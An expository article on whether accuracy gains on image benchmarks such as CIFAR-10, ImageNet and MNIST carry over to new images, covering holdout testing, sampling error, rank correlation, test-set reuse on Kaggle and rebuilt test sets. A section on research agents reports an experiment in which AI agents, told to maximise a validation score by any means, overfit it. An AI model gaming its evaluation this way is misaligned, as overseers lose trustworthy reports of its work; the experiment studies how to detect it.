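# Does Progress on Image Benchmarks Predict Progress on Real-World Image Tasks?

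## What a held-out test score can and cannot tell you

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "school bus" or "diseased leaf". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Researchers compare classifiers using benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed task, a fixed set of test images and a fixed scoring rule. The score is usually accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy on the best-known image benchmarks has risen steeply since 2010. How much of that rise carries over to other images matters to people who sort wildlife photographs or screen eye scans, because their images differ from those in the benchmarks and their purposes often do too.

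A benchmark score can support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model that scored 90% will also get about 90% of new images right. This is a claim about absolute accuracy, the share of images a model gets right on a given test set. The second is that a model that scored 90% is better than one that scored 85%, whatever either would score elsewhere. This is a claim about ranking, the order of several models by score.

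### The holdout method

Accuracy on the training images is poor evidence for either claim, because a large network can fit those images almost perfectly and still fail on others. The usual remedy is the holdout method. Suppose a birdwatching club has 40,000 photographs from garden feeders, each labeled with a species, and wants a classifier that names the bird. The club randomly splits the photographs into three sets. It fits the model on a training set of 25,000 images, then compares versions, such as networks of different sizes, on a validation set of 5,000 and keeps the best one. The club leaves the remaining 10,000 images, the test set, alone until it has made every choice. It then runs the finished model on them and counts the correct answers.

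Much of the method's appeal is that the club can train its model any way it likes. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. But slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) contrast the ideal workflow with a typical one, in which researchers download a dataset already split into training and test sets and tune their models without a validation set.

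The club has no special interest in those 10,000 photographs. It wants to know how the model will do on the next ones from the same feeders. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, set out the standard formulation. Let *f* be the model, let *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* be the *i*-th test image and its label, and let *n* be the number of test images. The loss ℓ is 0 when the model's label matches the recorded one and 1 when it does not. The empirical error is the average loss on the test set:

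$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The expected error is the average loss over the whole distribution that the test images came from, where *X* and *Y* stand for a random new image and its label:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Accuracy is one minus the error in both cases. The club can compute the empirical error, but it would need an endless supply of labelled photographs to know the expected error exactly. Three conditions together justify using the empirical error to estimate the expected error.

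The model must be independent of the test data. The most obvious violation is a test image that also appears in the training set. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of evaluation failures across machine learning, cites the example of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A tenth of its test images had duplicates in the training set, and model performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms when researchers removed the duplicates. The model also becomes less independent when researchers use earlier results on the same test set to choose it, which is known as adaptive overfitting.

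The test images must also be drawn independently from a single distribution. No one can check this directly, so the requirement mainly guides how data is collected and limits what the score can describe. The *Datasets* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes a case where the makers of a dataset had to enforce it. An early collection of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students. The makers of MNIST, the digit benchmark that grew out of this collection, mixed the two groups before splitting the data into training and test sets. An MNIST test score is therefore a fair estimate of performance on that mixture of writers, but it doesn't measure how well a model trained only on the employees' digits would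 read the students'.

Finally, there must be enough test images to support the conclusion being drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the three conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, a milder form of dependence between model and test set may only widen the margin of error.

### How large the sampling error is

If the conditions hold, the margin follows from the same arithmetic as an opinion poll. A model with true accuracy *a*, measured on *n* images, has a standard error of

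$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margin is widest at *a* = 0.5. With 10,000 images the standard error there is 0.005, so the measured accuracy is good to about one percentage point either way. At 90% accuracy the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. Halving it takes four times as many images. Small subsets fare much worse: for a single bird species with 100 test photographs and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin is nearly eight points.

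Comparing two models on the same images is often more precise than these figures suggest, because images that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose model P scores 80.5% and model Q scores 80.0% on 10,000 images, and they differ on 600 of them, with P right on 325 and Q right on 275. The standard error of the difference is then about √600 / 10,000, or 0.245 points, and the 95% margin is 0.48 points, slightly less than P's half-point lead. If the two models made their mistakes independently, they would differ on about 3,200 images and the margin would be 1.1 points, more than twice the lead. A ranking can therefore be more certain than the individual scores, but only when the models tend to fail on the same images.

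Small test sets can make a ranking very unstable. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest that used survey data on some 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. When researchers drew repeated samples from the evaluation data, the top model for predicting school grades changed in more than half of the samples.

All these margins cover only the luck of the draw. They say nothing about photographs from a different camera, country or season.

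### When every score falls and the ranking stays

This example uses four hypothetical models and three test sets. The original set is the benchmark researchers used to develop the models, and the other two contain new images.

| Model | Original set | New set 1 | New set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| B | 84% | 75% | 67% |
| C | 78% | 67% | 75% |
| D | 72% | 60% | 60% |

Every model scores 8 to 12 points lower on new set 1. Promising a customer 90% would therefore have been a mistake, although recommending model A would have been right. Scores also fall on new set 2, and models B and C swap places in the ranking.

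A rank correlation expresses how far two rankings agree as a number from −1, for exact reversal, to 1, for full agreement. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference *d* between each model's rank on one test set and its rank on the other. For *n* models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Every *d* is zero between the original set and new set 1, so ρ = 1. On new set 2, B drops one place and C rises one, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

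Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. A pair is concordant if the same model leads on both test sets and discordant if the lead changes:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four models make six pairs. Swapping B and C leaves five pairs concordant and makes one discordant, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's ρ for the same swap is 0.8, so a Spearman figure from one study is not directly comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

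Neither coefficient accounts for the size of the gaps. The result would be the same whether B and C were 6 points apart or 0.1, which is well inside the sampling error. Rank correlation also tends to be high when the models range from very weak to very strong, even if the order among the best three is close to random. Someone choosing a model today is usually choosing among the best three.

### How shared test sets became the norm

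The birdwatching club can use its own test set, but a benchmark needs many laboratories to accept the same one, a practice that took decades to form. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces it to research on machine reading of handwriting around 1960, when each group tested its method on its own samples. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and in 1963 Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine".

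Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method on hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt the method and ran it on the common data, their own set of characters, it reached only 19.6%. At least two things had changed, the handwriting and the team implementing the method, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. Bledsoe then trained on the characters of 40 writers and tested on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang call this probably the first documented split into training and test data. But the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, in a thread that the writer gwern reposted, lists such splits among Highleyman's own inventions.

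Government funding made this practice a requirement. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had funded AI research freely in the 1960s, but the money dried up in the 1970s after the promised results failed to appear. In 1986 a DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, revived funding for speech recognition under what is now called the common task framework. Every team worked on the same precisely defined task with shared data, and NIST, an outside party, measured the results on test data it had prepared. Funders could now follow progress without taking the researchers' word for it. Kenneth Church, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, recalled that people who had objected to being tested twice a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) also dates the general use of datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s.

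Most of the evidence about image classifiers comes from two later datasets. One, CIFAR-10, consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Its public split into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images has not changed since its release in the late 2000s. The dataset is small enough for a student to train a model on it in an afternoon.

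ImageNet is far larger. Its makers took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and searched Flickr and web search engines for matching pictures. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to confirm or reject each candidate. According to Barocas and colleagues, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part, and by 2011 the database had about 32,000 categories. But researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the classification data from the 2012 round of a yearly contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. This version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels private, so papers mostly report accuracy on the 50,000 public validation images, which serve as the test set.

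The 1,000 classes are an odd sample of the visible world. They include 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The many dog breeds reflect an interest at the time in telling very similar classes apart. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points and set off the turn to deep learning. These results use top-5 error, under which an answer is correct if the recorded label is among the model's five best guesses. Papers now more often report top-1 accuracy, where only the first guess counts.

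### From a score to a decision

The fall in error to 3.57% was measured on one set of images. Drawing a conclusion about image classification in general, or deciding what to buy, takes several further steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate these steps using tools that psychologists developed for intelligence and school tests. At each step, the conclusion may be about a model's error or only about its rank.

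They call the step from the test set to new images from the same distribution "generalization", and it requires only the three conditions above. "Extrapolation" is the further step to other benchmarks, as when the club assumes that the best model on ImageNet will also be the best on its feeder photographs. It requires that performance hold up across related problems and image sources, and that scores under one metric help predict scores under others. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments that run the models on the other datasets.

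Conceptualization is the step from the benchmark to the task in the ordinary sense, "recognising what is in a picture". Experiments alone cannot justify this step; one also has to argue that the benchmark's problem captures the task, that its images cover the variety within each class, and that the metric rewards what people would call success. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how the top-5 rule can fail on the last point. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, but five reasonable guesses about a dog in a street, including two other kinds of schnauzer, count as an error if the exact breed is missing.

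Moving from a score to a decision requires a rule for acting on the score that reflects what the user stands to gain and lose, treats different groups fairly and causes no harmful side effects in the wider system. (Their scheme also has a step for judging whether the best score so far marks a limit on what anyone could predict, which they need for the Fragile Families data and not for ImageNet.) An example from outside image recognition shows that a sound measurement of improvement may not be enough to justify using a system. In 2009 a team won Netflix's million-dollar prize by improving the accuracy of the company's film recommendations by 10%. As Orr and Kang recount, Netflix never put the winning system into service, because it combined 104 algorithms and the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering.

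Freiesleben and Zezulka use an analogy from the test theorist Michael Kane, who compared such steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others are sound. A broader conclusion needs more steps.

Liao and colleagues make a simpler distinction, between internal and external validity. They define a learning problem as a specific dataset plus a metric, such as ImageNet with top-1 accuracy, and a task as an abstract aim, such as classifying animals, that many learning problems can represent. Internal validity concerns the measurement within one learning problem. Threats to it include duplicate images, a test set too small to separate two models, and a new method that looks good only because researchers tuned the old one carelessly. External validity concerns how learning problems relate to each other and to the task. The CIFAR-100 duplicates are an internal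 fault, and removing them corrects the score, but cleaning the dataset would not show whether a model that does well on CIFAR-100 also does well on X-rays.

A later paper, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022), splits the external question again, into algorithm transfer and learning problem transfer. Algorithm transfer holds when one model's advantage over another persists on a different learning problem. Learning problem transfer holds when the models that raised a benchmark's scores over its history would also have raised scores on a second problem, once adapted to it. A single method that exploits a quirk of one dataset can fail to transfer even while the field as a whole improves on both problems.

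## Kaggle competitions and the reuse of test sets

A team working on CIFAR-10 typically trains a network, checks its test accuracy, changes something and checks again. Other teams read the published scores and build on the best models. Hardt explained in *The reusable holdout* (2015) that this breaks the independence between model and test data that the holdout method requires. Every measured accuracy is partly luck, because some models happen to suit the test images. Picking the highest score favours lucky models, and the next round of work may build on that luck. Test scores can then keep rising without any improvement in accuracy on new images.

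### How bad it could get

Suppose first that researchers fix *k* models before anyone sees a test result. The more models they test, the likelier it is that at least one gets a misleading score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit. With *n* test images, the chance that any of the *k* measured accuracies is off by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)), which is of order √(log *k* / *n*). With 10,000 images and 1,000 models, all the scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. Testing a million models would widen the margin only to 3.0 points.

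But when each model may depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error is of order √(*k*/*n*), which for the same numbers is √0.1, or about 32 points. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, note that a simple strategy can reach this order. In Blum and Hardt's version, every image has one of two labels. An attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%. The attacker then submits, for each image, the label that most of those lists chose. Each of those lists is right slightly more often than chance on these images, and the vote combines these small advantages. The attacker has not looked at any of the images, so the true accuracy is still 50%.

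Such formulas leave out constant factors. With 10,000 images, a surviving list is correct on about 50.4% of the images on average, and a majority vote of 500 such lists scores about 57%. The attack therefore gains about 7 points from 1,000 submissions, rather than 32. With 10,000 submissions, the score would rise to about 71%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard, the final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but got about half of the other 8,000 right.

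Organisers can protect a test set by limiting what its scores reveal. In the reusable holdout, which Hardt developed with five colleagues, competitors get information about the test data only through a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much any single example can influence the result. The number of safe uses then grows roughly with the square of the number of test examples. If organisers release exact scores, the worst-case attack can ruin a test set after a number of uses proportional to its size.

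### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, is a good place to look for damage from test set reuse. Participants receive the test examples without labels and submit predictions for all of them. During the contest, Kaggle shows each team its score on one part of the test set, the public part. The final ranking uses scores on the private part, which Kaggle hides until the contest ends. Participants don't know which examples belong to which part. If the split is random, a systematic drop from public to private accuracy suggests adaptive overfitting.

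In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy. They plotted public against private accuracy for every submission, then for the top 10% by public score, where adaptation should be strongest. They also calculated how often a random re-split of the test set would produce a gap between the two scores as large as the one observed.

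Across all submissions, public and private accuracy rose together in all but one of the competitions scored by accuracy. In Cdiscount's Image Classification Challenge, which drew 5,859 submissions and had more than 500,000 public test examples, the two scores agreed closely even among the top 10% of submissions. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, which drew 24,532 submissions, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part, at accuracies around 55%. In a speech recognition contest of similar size, the top submissions did slightly better on the private part.

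The re-split test gave some evidence of overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would produce. The excess was larger among the top 10% of submissions and smaller among each team's first submission, as we would expect if teams had adapted to the test set. But with nearly 200,000 test examples, as in the Allstate contest, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The test also treats submissions as independent, though many teams probably used the same software libraries. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

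Averaged over all submissions, the gap between public and private accuracy was between −2 and +2 points in most competitions, and centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, on recognising the surface under a robot, the organisers confirmed that a problem with the split had made the public and private test sets systematically different. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A third had a public test set of 90 examples, and the last two had private test sets of 209 and 100. The gap shrank among the best submissions in these competitions, so Roelofs and colleagues do not count them as cases of adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Medical imaging contests often have fewer.

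This evidence is mainly about scores. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because, when many teams have nearly equal scores, random differences change their order even without overfitting. That is a good reason to leave ranks out of a study of overfitting, but the same random differences make rank an unreliable guide for someone choosing among those teams' models.

### Twenty-five years of MNIST

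A Kaggle test set goes out of use when its contest ends, but researchers have tested models on the same 10,000 MNIST digits since the 1990s. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only those 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost digits from the original NIST images, using some old code and a two-paragraph published description of how MNIST was made. They refined their procedure until its output matched the official training digits almost pixel for pixel.

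Nobody could have adapted a model to the 50,000 recovered MNIST digits, and they came from the same pool as the official ones. They therefore allow a cleaner comparison than the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which also largely preserved the ranking of models but may contain harder images. The table gives the error rates for ten of the models that Yadav and Bottou trained on the official training set. The TFKR models are entries in an online MNIST challenge.

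| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a (several networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |

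Every model did worse on the recovered digits. Accuracy fell by only 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points, but the models had made so few errors that this meant 8% to 43% more of them. Adaptation to the official test set may not explain the whole drop. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit by looking up the most similar training digits, has almost nothing to tune, yet its error also rose by 0.24 points. The official digits may be a little easier, since half of them came from just 48 writers.

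Only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the ranking, VGG-11 with ResNet-18 and LeNet-5 with TFKR-b, which gives a Spearman coefficient of 0.98 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.91. In each pair, one model had classified only four more of the official 10,000 test digits correctly than the other.

### Why practice beats the worst case

The random-guess attack collects tiny advantages from hundreds of exact scores. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's alternative leaderboard, releases a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, which hides the tiny advantages the attack needs. A team can clear the margin only a limited number of times before its error reaches zero, so the leaderboard reveals little about the hidden labels.

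With a suitable margin, the error of the Ladder's best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* test images, no matter how the team chooses its models. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 12 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1,000 submissions, and about 13 points for a million submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle did, with a few changes in the top ten.

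Researchers who use the test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best, and ignore small changes in score, in effect simulate the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers do this without knowing it. The Kaggle results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not test it directly.

Mania and colleagues offer another explanation: models tend to be right and wrong on the same images. They compared every pair among 66 ImageNet models and found that the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. Given the models' accuracies, that figure would have been 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. When two models succeed and fail on mostly the same images, chance raises or lowers their scores in much the same way, so testing the second adds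 little risk of a misleadingly high score.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, and accounting for the similarity between models raises that about fourfold. The limit rises to around 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent. These figures apply to models fixed in advance. When researchers choose models based on earlier scores, the count must include every model they might have tried if those scores had been different, so the limit needs to be large. Mania and colleagues also cite work by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt suggesting that a large number of classes makes overfitting from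 test-set reuse harder.

Shared mistakes help rankings even more than scores, as with models P and Q earlier, and Yadav and Bottou show that this advantage grows when researchers reuse a test set. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images and another makes 170. Only the first is wrong on 40 of the images, and only the second is wrong on 10. Researchers could make 4,545 such comparisons and still conclude with 95% confidence that the first classifier is worse. After only 50 experiments, however, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point, too wide to separate it from the second's 1.7%. The calculation assumes that researchers choose the comparisons beforehand, but it shows why a ranking can stay useful long after the scores have become unreliable.

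### Automated research agents

Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed a further explanation in 2021, based on how briefly an expert can describe a successful model. Researchers may have looked at thousands of test scores, but the result is often a short recipe consisting of a type of network, a training method and a few settings. A short recipe can contain little information about the quirks of particular test images. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* using AI agents, which can start afresh with no memory of earlier results.

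An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus model worked on eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For up to several hundred rounds, it edited training code and saw the resulting model's score on a validation set. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received only that summary and the training data, and its model matched the original to within 5% on 38 of 41 occasions. Without a summary, the third agent did only as well as the first agent's first attempt.

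All three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the short summaries left out necessary details. The 5% tolerance is also generous, because for a model with 90% accuracy it amounts to 4.5 points, more than the usual gap between leading models. The mathematical guarantee is weak even for such short messages. With 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 5,000 validation images, it only puts the score within about 19 points of the true value. The experiment is better evidence that agents' strategies are simple than that their exact scores are right.

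Bertran and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on data it had never queried. On the five classification tasks, a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements guaranteed each score to within 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The guarantees were tight enough to confirm that the best models in a run were better than early ones.

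To check that the method could detect overfitting, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. The agents set 102 new best validation scores, 38 of which were more than 10% better than the corresponding results on unseen data. Agents working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of these 38 scores, but failed on only 6 of the other 64.

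A final score can be nearly accurate even when many of the decisions behind it were wrong. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied an agent that improves a classifier over 200 rounds, proposing up to eight changes in each. The classifier predicted forest type from tabular data, and every round used the same evaluation set. In one setup, this set had 2,000 examples and the rule was to accept whichever change raised the score most. The classifier's true improvement averaged 7.04 points over 30 runs, and the score overstated it by only 0.43 points. But 75 of the roughly 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 unseen examples. Under the worst acceptance rule, the share of such changes was 20.7%.

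Each of those changes means that two successive versions were ranked in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues' own method shows the agent only whether a change was accepted, and requires stronger evidence in later rounds. It accepted no false improvements and reached almost the same final accuracy.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Some researchers use no separate validation set. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, checks the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scores best on ImageNet's public validation images, which usually serve as the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much the related shortcut of choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by their test results inflates scores.

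The researchers trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a set of one-dimensional signals modelled on MNIST, and three language tasks. On each benchmark, they tested eight network designs, with 30 runs per design. Each run used a new random split of the data and trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings. In every run, they picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy, then compared the two on the test set.

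On CIFAR-10, choosing by test accuracy raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points, less than the ordinary variation between runs. There was no gain in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. The inflation was larger on the MNIST-like signals, at 0.72 to 1.56 points. The eight designs ranked the same under both methods on these two benchmarks, and on the language tasks at most one neighbouring pair changed places.

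This holds only if everyone tunes in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 44 layers beat a VGG network by 93.61% to 93.58% when both were tuned on the validation set. If the VGG team alone had tuned on the test set, its network would have scored 93.71% and won. The experiment also tests a milder kind of reuse, since random search does not use earlier scores to choose what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by earlier results could inflate scores more, and that their design does not capture many teams reusing one test set for years.

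### When a benchmark has more than one winner

The Ladder's protection depends on having a single ranking. Suppose model A has error rates of 10% on one task and 90% on another, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% and 10%. A is best for a user who cares only about the first task, B for one who weights the tasks equally, and C for one who cares only about the second. Each model sets a record under a different weighting, and each record reveals a little more about the hidden test data.

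In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) worked out how large a test set must be for a given accuracy when users may weight the criteria as they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log *k*, as it does for models fixed in advance. But once the number of criteria is itself of order log *k*, the required size grows with √*k*, as fast as for a benchmark that must answer arbitrary adaptive questions.

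They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, using a variant of the random-guess method. Each submission randomly assigned every question to one of two existing models, and a final submission combined the promising assignments by majority vote. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final submission came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new records in the average score, and in 95.2% when it showed the task-by-task results of every submission that no earlier one had dominated. It never came first on held-out questions.

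The attack therefore corrupted the top of the ranking as well as the scores. Requiring a clear improvement helped much more when there was only one score. On one benchmark, a half-point margin cut the rate of false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task-by-task results. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. ImageNet papers mostly rank models by a single accuracy figure, which is closer to the case the Ladder covers.

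## The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

MNIST's creators prepared 50,000 test digits that nobody used for two decades. No such reserve is known for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so a team of four researchers went back to the original image sources and built new test sets by the old recipes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tested 30 models on new CIFAR-10 images. A year later the same four extended the work to 34 CIFAR-10 models and 67 ImageNet models, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

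### Following the original recipes

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines, and many unused images remained under the same nouns. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search term and kept the 25 most common terms in each class, because the class names don't show how unusual the mix of images is. The most common term in "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the students who labelled the original images and followed their instruction sheet to pick about 9,000 candidates. A second took the role of the supervisors and removed unclear images. The team then drew about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original proportions, leaving out near-duplicates of any CIFAR-10 image.

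For ImageNet, the researchers wanted to match the public validation images, nearly all of which came from Flickr. They searched Flickr for photographs from the year after ImageNet's collection ended, or from the two years after for classes with too few images. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidates.

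Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that contained a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. Every grid included some original validation images, so the same people judged old and new pictures. The researchers chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, aiming to match how often workers had ticked the old ones. They then checked every image by eye and replaced the bad ones, over 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues. This checking raised one ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so it can't have caused the drop that followed. The team ran no models on either set until the images were final.

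### Lower scores in nearly the same order

The table shows five models from each benchmark. The ranks are out of 34 on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
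| cudaconvnet (an early neural network) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues report an ImageNet drop of 11 to 14 points, and in their full results the neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6. They illustrate the size of the drop with top-5 accuracy, which fell from 96% to 90% for the best model of 2018. On the old data, the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet contest winners had scored 89% and 93%, so the drop amounts to about five years of progress.

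The order of the models hardly changed, with none moving more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet. The published ranks give Spearman coefficients of 0.98 and 0.997, which are high partly because the models' scores vary so widely, from 21% to 83% on the old ImageNet images. The top four ImageNet entries, two versions each of PNASNet and NASNet, scored 82.5% to 82.9% on the old images and 72.1% to 72.2% on the new ones, where the model that had been fourth came first. Spearman's coefficient for those four alone is −0.8. Each new score has a margin of about 0.9 points, so the new ranking doesn't show which of the four is better, and the old ranking was little more informative.

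### What the fitted lines predict

When the researchers plotted new accuracy against old, the models fell close to a straight line on both benchmarks. In percentages, the lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images. For the new images, the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The line was fitted partly to ResNet-152's own results, so this is a check on the fit rather than a forecast, but the 0.3-point error is small compared with the 11-point drop.

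Both slopes are greater than 1, so an extra point on the old test set corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one, and better models lost less accuracy. The gap would still close only at impossible scores, about 105% for CIFAR-10 (72.7 / 0.69) and 184% for ImageNet (20.2 / 0.11). A model with a perfect old score would get 96.3% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 90.8% on the new ImageNet images.

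We shouldn't take those last figures too literally. The CIFAR-10 line predicted 93.6% for the best model, which scored 95.5%. On ImageNet, a perfect score would require matching errors in the labels, since *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong. The ImageNet line also fails badly for weak models. Recht and colleagues left three models that predate deep learning out of the fit, and the line predicts 3.3% for the weakest of them, which actually scored 15.0%.

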